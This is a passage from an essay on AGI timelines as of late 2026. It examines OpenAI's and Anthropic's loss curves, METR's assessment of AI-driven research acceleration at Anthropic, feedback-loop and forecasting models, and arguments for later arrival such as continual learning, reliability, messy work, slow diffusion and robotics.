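The most plausible alternative explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Greg Brockman described a model finished around March 2026 similarly. In the months that followed, the company could also use its supply of chips, which had grown faster than its training runs. If this explanation is right, the steep line is a one-off, and the middle row of the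 table is a better guide to the future than the top row. Loss would still be falling nearly twice as fast as the pre-2026 line suggests, but not close to seven times as fast.

Slow progress in pretraining before 2026 supports this, because any recovery looks dramatic after a slow period. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5.

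Part of the flat stretch could also be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress if OpenAI did not correct for it. The test sample was also small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

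Anthropic's loss figures provide a partial check. Kaplan presented them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to Pachocki, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.04 a year. Anthropic used different test data, so its values can't be compared with OpenAI's, but its own rate roughly doubled. This may overstate the change, because the November model was unreleased and a company's unreleased models are ahead of the ones it sells. METR also finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och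 kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Still, Anthropic's doubling is better evidence of a general speed-up than OpenAI's sevenfold jump, because Anthropic had no flat stretch comparable to OpenAI's.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability, because it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3, at 0.876, but scored only 137. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as it does for the best such models overall. Roughly half of the progress in open-weight models would therefore not show up in a loss curve.

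The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index show no break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use long answers. If models got better at this while loss was flat, their scores could have risen then, leaving no sharp break when loss began to fall. Until someone confirms this, the sevenfold acceleration in loss is poor grounds for expecting AI capabilities to accelerate as much.

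### Algorithms still need chips

OpenAI's record doesn't show how much computation each model used, so Raschka wants to see the same chart plotted against computation. Without that, we can't tell how much of the progress came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs. Anthropic has disclosed more. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far fewer. That figure is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4 more than three years earlier. Agent-1, the model that the fictional company in *AI 2027* used in 2026, took at least forty times as much computation to train as these models.

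The companies have therefore made much more progress than the size of their training runs would suggest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithms account for most of the recent gains, and that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run. If he is right, the slowdown in the worked example is probably too severe. With growth of 0.6 factors a year after 2030, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 is 70%, compared with 55% at 0.3.

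But Kaplan also calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use it to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. Chip and power shortages could therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms even if the final training runs stay small. The slowdown would be smaller if researchers, or the AI systems that increasingly do their work, could learn as much from fewer experiments.

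## AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts of AGI in 2027 depend on AI systems taking over much of the research that produces better AI systems. Each improvement in AI speeds up research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But each improvement also uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain tend to be harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one.

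### When the loop accelerates

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips, and a discovery halves the computing power that the AI needs. The company can now run twice as much AI labour on the same chips. The next discovery of that size will be harder and take d times as much work as the last. If labour were all that mattered, it would take d ÷ 2 times as long. Progress would speed up if d were below 2 and slow down if it were above 2.

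Researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. A common way to combine the two is the Cobb-Douglas function from economics:

research speed = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, a is 0.5, and doubling the labour makes research only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency takes d ÷ 2^a times as long as the one before, so the loop accelerates when 2^a is greater than d. The table shows how long three successive doublings would take if the first took a year.

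| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | If only labour matters | If labour and a fixed supply of experiment compute matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12, 7 and 4 months | 12, 10 and 9 months |
| 1.41 times | 12, 8 and 6 months | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 2 times | 12, 12 and 12 months | 12, 17 and 24 months |
| 3 times | 12, 18 and 27 months | 12, 25 and 54 months |

Forecasters disagree about which row and column of the table are closest to real AI research. Erdil, who gives a software-only singularity a low probability, in effect expects one of the slower cases. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham have modelled whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself, according to *Notes*, METR's list of its informal research.

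The supply of chips is growing, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that tripling compute every year would by itself multiply the input to research by about 1.6 a year. Progress could therefore stay fast even if the loop is too weak to accelerate on its own. But most discoveries about training help only once the company has trained a new model with them. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that the delay makes a very fast intelligence explosion less likely.

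As of late 2026, AI research still depends on people, who limit its speed. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can finish projects only twice as fast until AI also speeds up the other half. The acceleration that forecasters have in mind for 2027 requires AI to take over choosing and interpreting experiments as well as coding them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

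The most direct evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks from mid-August, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

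METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

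The confidence interval covers only statistical error, and the choice of analysis matters at least as much. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its models' earlier scores, which would make 1.9 too high, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 less reliable.

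Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed, which someone could still argue from the public models alone. But if the earlier models are dated by their public release, adding unreleased ones at the end exaggerates the recent slope, as it may in Anthropic's loss figures.

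Benchmark scores can also rise faster than useful ability. METR found in March that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. A constant gap between scores and useful ability wouldn't affect a comparison between two growth rates, but a company that tuned its models harder for benchmarks in 2026 than in 2025 would appear to accelerate. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturated and that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade.

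### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. An index rising 1.9 times as fast has gained an extra 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which fits the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 for AI's contribution. METR's 1.9 estimate shocked forecasters, but if its all-developer figure of 1.4 is right, the same share would put AI's contribution at only about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, one of the best-informed forecasters, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so 1.3 would be at the top of his range.

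The evidence for the 80% is mostly secret. METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. However, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it could do so soon.

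However, AI companies also use compute to run experiments. The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with that position. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that compute for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. A company that can run many more experiments will find better algorithms sooner, even if its researchers are no more productive. If its staff started using much better AI in the same months, they could easily give the AI too much of the credit. If Tadepalli is right, the pace will depend on how fast Anthropic can buy chips, and the loop is weaker than METR's 80% implies.

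Readers can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to share its highest-level conclusions. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team did not fully agree. The public therefore has to trust the judgement of a small group. One member of the group had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

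Anthropic appears to have understated how much AI speeds up its research, even though it was about to sell shares and had a reason to exaggerate. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

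### How much faster the researchers would have to be

To double the pace of progress, researchers must become far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates the required increase in three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so better algorithms must supply the extra progress. If algorithms normally account for a share s of progress, they have to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as usual to double the overall rate. The required speedup is 3 times if algorithms and compute normally contribute equally, and 2.5 times if algorithms contribute two-thirds. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

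The second step separates labour from experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows as before, research speed rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve three times as fast then takes nine times the labour, so Cotra's range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.

| Normal share of progress from algorithms | Required speed-up in algorithmic progress | Required speed-up in labour |
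|---|---|---|
| All | 2 times | 4 times |
| Two-thirds | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Half | 3 times | 9 times |
| 30% | 4.3 times | 19 times |

The last row uses the growth rates from Patel and Han's small training runs and the compute estimates in *AI 2027*. It is probably too pessimistic for Anthropic, whose chief science officer credits algorithms with most of the company's recent gains. A 19-fold speed-up would be hard to believe, so the derivation works best for a company that depends heavily on algorithms.

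The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI made much difference, companies hired enough people and bought enough chips to keep progress steady anyway. At twice the pace, they use up ideas twice as fast, while the human workforce grows at about the same rate as before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary labour speed-up is perhaps 10 times, though it could be substantially more or less.

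Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. They would have to think, read, write and discuss ten times as fast, as well as code. Giving every researcher nine colleagues would achieve much less, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from using internal models. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the derived estimate. The match supports the estimate less than it seems to, because the derivation allows anything from 4 times to well above 10, and because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

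### Feeling faster and being faster

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known test of whether developers can judge how much AI speeds up their work. Experienced open-source developers worked on real issues in their projects, and METR randomly chose the issues on which they could use AI. Random assignment matters because developers would otherwise probably use AI on the tasks that suit it. Afterwards the developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower.

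That result is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because the developers used models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some had little practice with such tools. But it did show that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

METR ran another study with newer models and published the results in February 2026. The developers were now between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks these numbers are too low, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that would take it away for some tasks. Kwa says this preference is strong enough to rule out a proper randomized trial. In a separate METR survey, engineers and researchers put their own speed-up at around 2 times, which is probably too high given what happened in 2025. For people outside the leading companies, the actual speed-up in early 2026 was probably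 between those figures.

Estimates for people inside the companies are higher. In *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from just before the announcement of Claude Mythos, Greenblatt estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Anthropic's staff gave a typical figure of 4 in surveys that spring. The estimates are for slightly different things, but that doesn't seem enough to explain such a large gap.

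METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt an Anthropic survey that the company had cited in February as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic was using the survey to argue that AI was contributing less to research, so not all of the company's reporting errors exaggerate the speed-up.

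### What eight times as much code implies

Counting code is a way to measure productivity without relying on people's own estimates. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Kwa estimates the speed-up for a whole researcher from that figure. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI doesn't help with anything else. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the speed-up is the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the time:

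8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The overall speed-up is roughly 2.7 to 3.1 times whether or not extra code can mostly make up for less thinking. If it mostly can't, researchers would have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. If it mostly can, they would have spent nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold gain per hour would be enough.

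Kwa's estimate is weakest in assuming that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line written by hand. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as much code per issue (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for that lowers the estimate to about 2. AI also encourages people to write code they would otherwise have skipped. METR staff, for example, had redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone, but notes that some colleagues disagree. Any help with reading, planning or analysis would add to that effect.

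Part of the gap between 2.5 and Cotra's 10 comes from the third step of the derivation, and part comes from the date, since Kwa's data end in June and code output per person had more than tripled in the two quarters before that. But much of it comes from the choice among METR's figures. Without the third step, an AI contribution of 1.7 implies a labour speed-up of about 4 to 6, while the contribution of 1.3 from the all-developer analysis implies only 2.1 to 2.6. The evidence from code fits a contribution of 1.3 well. It fits 1.7 only if AI was already helping a great deal with work other than coding or its effect grew very quickly over the summer.

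### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project simulates the feedback loop in three stages. In the first, AI automates more and more coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, its research taste improves until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI researchers improve AI without needing people, and progress either accelerates rapidly or slows because of diminishing returns and a shortage of compute. The forecasters run the simulation thousands of times with different assumptions to get a distribution of dates for each milestone.

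The most important input to the first stage is how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The model originally estimated this from METR's time horizons, but forecasters disagree about how long the required tasks are and whether the trend will speed up. In August the group added two other ways to estimate it, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue.

The group's preferred basis for forecasting is coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies write software because of AI. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help at all, so the forecasters track the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when an Automated Coder arrives. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and would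 put the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

The next table repeats this calculation from mid-August 2026 with other estimates.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Excess doubles every 3.5 months | Excess doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's follow-up trial | March 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's follow-up trial | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | November 2027 | May 2028 |
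| 4 | Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The same method predicts an Automated Coder anywhere from May 2027 to spring 2030, depending on whose estimate of current uplift is used. The doubling time also comes largely from self-reports. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Correcting for Claude Mythos, which was above the long-term trend, lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. The forecasters argue that exaggeration by staff doesn't matter much if its extent stays the same. That holds if staff multiply the excess by a constant factor, such as two or three. If they instead add a fixed amount because AI feels helpful, the early figure of 1.25 could reflect no real benefit, in which case the true doubling time would be impossible to calculate.

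Revenue reflects what customers actually pay for the models' work, so it is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. AI Futures Project reported in April that Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits, none of which determines when coding becomes fully automatic. In August, all three anchors gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. The group found this somewhat encouraging, though the rest of the model is the same for each anchor.

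The model's third stage assumes that going from SAR to TED-AI, which surpasses experts in nearly every field, mainly takes more AI research. Many people with later timelines reject this assumption. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only whether AI is automating AI research. Its findings don't address whether an AI that excels at AI research could quickly produce one that excels at advising surgeons or at diplomacy, which may require data from those professions.

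### The November methods

METR's report surprised the AI Futures Project, since even Kokotajlo had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance. When the group introduced its model in December 2025, its forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than that of the model behind *AI 2027*. It attributed a significant part of that change to expecting smaller such speed-ups before coding is fully automated.

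Lifland and colleagues responded by forecasting SAR in several ways.

| Method | What it extrapolates | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only those simulated runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more each point on the capabilities index adds to research speed than earlier points did | July or December 2027 |
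| Davidson's toy model | A software-only singularity, which brings superintelligence in about a year | Some time in 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date, February 2027, is also the easiest to doubt. The forecasters arrived at it by keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate, without changing the model. Since few runs match, those that remain have unusual combinations of assumptions. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of training on its own, or with the useless evaluations that models designed at METR's request. The forecasters also tried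 keeping only runs in which the speed-up had been 1.2 times in May, which moved the forecast later because many of the excluded runs rose to 1.7 even more steeply.

Extrapolating research taste relies on more cautious assumptions. It assumes that progress continues at its recent speed and that automation adds nothing further, yet it still gives SAR in the second half of 2027. Its accuracy depends mostly on measurements of how good AI's research taste is now and how fast it is improving. Research taste is much harder to test than coding, because it may take months to find out whether an experiment was a good choice, and there is no set of correct answers to check against.

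The latest date, mid-2028, comes from the method that relies most directly on staff self-reports. The forecasters acknowledge that those reports may be too high, which would make the date later. They also think the assumption of exponential growth may be too cautious, in which case the date would be earlier.

The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Anthropic supplied the index scores, the automation chart and the self-reports, and METR's estimate of AI's contribution determines which simulated runs are kept. Davidson's toy model assumes that the loop is strong enough to explode with a fixed supply of chips, which is the main point in dispute. An error in Anthropic's data or in METR's reading of it would therefore move most of the dates in the same direction.

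In February 2026, before most of this evidence existed, Kwa built a simpler, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model. It predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The acceleration that METR measured is a good reason to expect an earlier date. How much earlier depends on whether 1.9 or 1.4 is more accurate, and METR's published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

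## Reasons to expect a later date

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models faster on well-specified tasks. People who expect AGI in the mid-2030s or later can accept that finding. They doubt that progress in coding and mathematics will carry over to the rest of human work, or they expect employers, factories or governments to delay AGI.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills while working. AI models' lack of it was Patel's main reason for expecting a long wait. His argument goes roughly like this:

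1. People are valuable at work largely because they build up context, learn from their failures and pick up small improvements as they go.
2. A model's numbers stop changing when training ends, so it brings nothing from one job to the next except whatever notes it can read.
3. Developers can't make up for this by training a model for every job in advance, because each workplace needs its own mixture of skills.

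If all three premises are true, AI can't replace most office workers until someone invents a better way for it to learn, and forecasters can't use trend lines to predict when that will happen.

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes a summary in which Patel used this to explain why the largest American companies had not reorganized their work around AI. He thought the reason was that it was hard to get normal human labour out of the models, not that managers were stodgy. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added evidence from the AI companies' spending. They were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If a system that learns like a person were close, most of that money would be wasted, because the system could learn Excel at work.

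The premise that models carry nothing over from earlier work is the easiest to attack, because agents can keep files and reread them, and a longer context window holds more of a job's history. These methods work well for facts, such as which day the baker delivers. The Stockholm café's agent lost track of its old orders, and better record-keeping would probably have fixed that. Notes work less well for skills. People can't learn to ride a bicycle from a manual, and it is unclear whether an agent could learn from notes to judge how much food a quiet café needs.

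Patel still thinks models are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't work as his video editor. However, he now expects this to change sooner than he once did, because he thinks AI that excels at machine-learning research will make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected that researchers can't improve a metric until someone has defined it, and that turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't game is most of the work. Patel suggested measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or testing whether one trained only on text written before 1700 could work out general relativity. The video-game test measures learning speed directly, but a game gives a score within minutes and allows unlimited restarts, while a new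 employee may wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Patel's answer makes it more likely that automated research will improve at least part of the missing ability, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long the rest will take.

### Reliability and eyesight

AGI may also arrive later because models that can prove theorems still fail at some simple tasks. Employers can leave AI unsupervised only if it almost never makes such mistakes. If reliability improves slowly, AI that can do most jobs will arrive well after AI that can do the hardest parts of those jobs.

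Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the problem with 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. The team, all from Google, wrote the questions to be easy for people and embarrassing for a model to get wrong. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four, an original and three variants with different names, wording or layout. The team kept an original only if at least one of five leading models had failed it at least once in four tries and at least three out of four people had solved it without tools.

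Each of 18 models then answered every question six times. The usual score is the chance that a single answer is right. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models scored 96–98% on the usual score and averaged 86% on the stricter one.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, vision questions only |
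|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

A model that was right 97.8% of the time and made its errors at random would get all 16 right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because nearly all its errors were on a few questions it got wrong every time. An employer can find weaknesses like these and give those tasks to a person. Across all 18 models, though, only about half the shortfall came from questions a model always failed. The rest came from questions it sometimes got right, and those failures are harder to guard against.

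Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects. More reasoning barely helped on vision questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its stricter score rose by only 3 points on vision, compared with 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of vision, found in its pilot that badly written questions can also cause errors that look like failures of perception. Bad questions probably explain few of the errors here, because Kelly's team threw out 115 of its 251 remaining families after checking them for ambiguity and other faults.

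The exam is weaker evidence for a late date than its headline result suggests. The people who tried the original questions got 90.8% right, less than the best models score on a single try, and nobody gave them the stricter test. If their errors were independent, they would get all four of four different questions right only 68% of the time. The questions also overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the team chose ones that a model had already got wrong.

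The models are also improving quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and by late November GPT-6.2 Astra had cut the shortfall on the stricter test from 16.6% to 7.6%. The last few errors may be the hardest to remove, but if progress continues at close to this rate, simple mistakes are a poor reason to add a decade to a forecast.

### Messy work

Most jobs involve unclear goals, late feedback and other people who change their minds. AI has improved fastest at well-defined tasks with checkable answers, so forecasters who extend trends from those tasks are assuming that messy work will follow soon after. Wiblin considers the gap between the two kinds of work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it are rather odd, and include simulated vending machines, the real café and shop, and the AI Village, where agents organize live events.

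AI systems have made profits running simulated vending machines but lost money running real businesses, which fits the argument for a later date. Real founders have to find their own customers, whereas a simulation generates them.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, is a broader test. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural designs and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. This result predates even Claude Opus 4.5, so it is useful as a baseline but not as a description of agents in late 2026. In Epoch AI's more recent trial on its own daily work, the best models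 still fell short.

Larger demonstrations are often hard to interpret. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google did not define what counted as human intervention and released neither the code nor the logs. Students often build toy operating systems, so the agents could have copied public code. The critics still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. The length of the prompt matters most for forecasts, because deciding what to build is much of the messy part of a software project, and people had apparently done a lot of it before the agents began.

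AI's progress on messy work may lag behind its progress on software. A lag of two to four years, as for a field whose time horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's, would move a 2027 forecast to between 2029 and 2031. This argument alone would support a forecast in the mid-2030s only if AI were further behind on messy work or improving at it more slowly, and nobody has measured either well enough to tell.

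### Slow diffusion

Some people expect AI to change the economy slowly, however capable it becomes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

In his slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the products, to make simple apps for themselves, for example. Finally, habits and organizations adapt, and software might become extremely personalized. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, because companies have to develop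 products, reorganize work and satisfy regulators. If those limits come from people and organizations, better models won't raise them much.

They have kept to this position through 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative but still expected "human and organizational change" to limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities do. They also founded a research organization to study such bottlenecks.

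In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He therefore doesn't rule out the event that the AI Futures Project forecasts for 2027, but he says that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The economic figures available in the first half of 2026 were consistent with this. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the writer Derek Thompson's observations that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue in May and OpenAI's in November add up to about $97 billion, some of it from abroad. That is a large sum for two young companies, but it equals only roughly 0.3% of American output,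 too little to show up clearly in national growth.

These figures would look much the same shortly before a rapid transformation, so they can't settle the argument. They also predate the models released in the autumn. Unemployment is a particularly insensitive measure, since it can stay low when companies stop hiring graduates for desk jobs if those graduates find other work.

AI companies have adopted AI quickly in their own work. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 at the end. The companies chose these measures, and an expensive agent isn't necessarily useful. But an AI company can change how it works within weeks without a customer's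 permission, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to stop AI from speeding up AI research.

Slow diffusion delays AI's economic effects, but the capability can still arrive early. A forecast of when AI will first surpass experts can therefore mostly leave it out. The main exception is if AI has to learn jobs by doing them, because slow adoption by employers would then delay the experience AI needs to become capable.

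Some effects of AI could come sooner. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can misuse AI without first reorganizing a large company. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also concede that AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if capabilities stop improving. That uncertainty should also apply to predictions of slow change.

### Physical work

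HLMI includes every task, so it can't arrive before machines can fit a kitchen and repair a roof. AGI would arrive later under definitions like this if robots lag behind software, which seems likely. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, but nobody has a comparable record of the movements and forces involved in physical work. Robots also have to learn in real time unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace practice, and they can break things when they make mistakes.

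*Humanity's First Exam* found weaknesses in AI models that would be especially troublesome for a robot. About a third of the models' wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 16% involved a partly hidden object, such as one of several keys bunched on a ring. A robot that made such a mistake could drop what it was handling.

According to Patel, Erdil expects robots to be able to fold laundry by the end of 2027. That would still leave much harder physical jobs, such as plumbing in an unfamiliar bathroom. Laundry is relatively easy because it is soft, comes in a few familiar shapes and isn't damaged by being dropped. The Metaculus median for full AGI is three years later than the one for weak AGI, which suggests how much time a robot requirement might add, though the two sets of tests also differ in other ways.

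Only some milestones require large numbers of robots. A few machines that could do any physical job would satisfy the physical part of HLMI, because the definition concerns feasibility. Cotra's self-sufficient AI population would need enough robots to run mines, power stations and chip factories. If manufacturers built 100,000 capable robots in the first year and tripled production every year, which would be extraordinarily fast for heavy machinery, they would still need seven years to build 100 million. Superintelligent engineers might shorten this a great deal with better designs, but they would have to start with existing factories.

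### Limits of the current method

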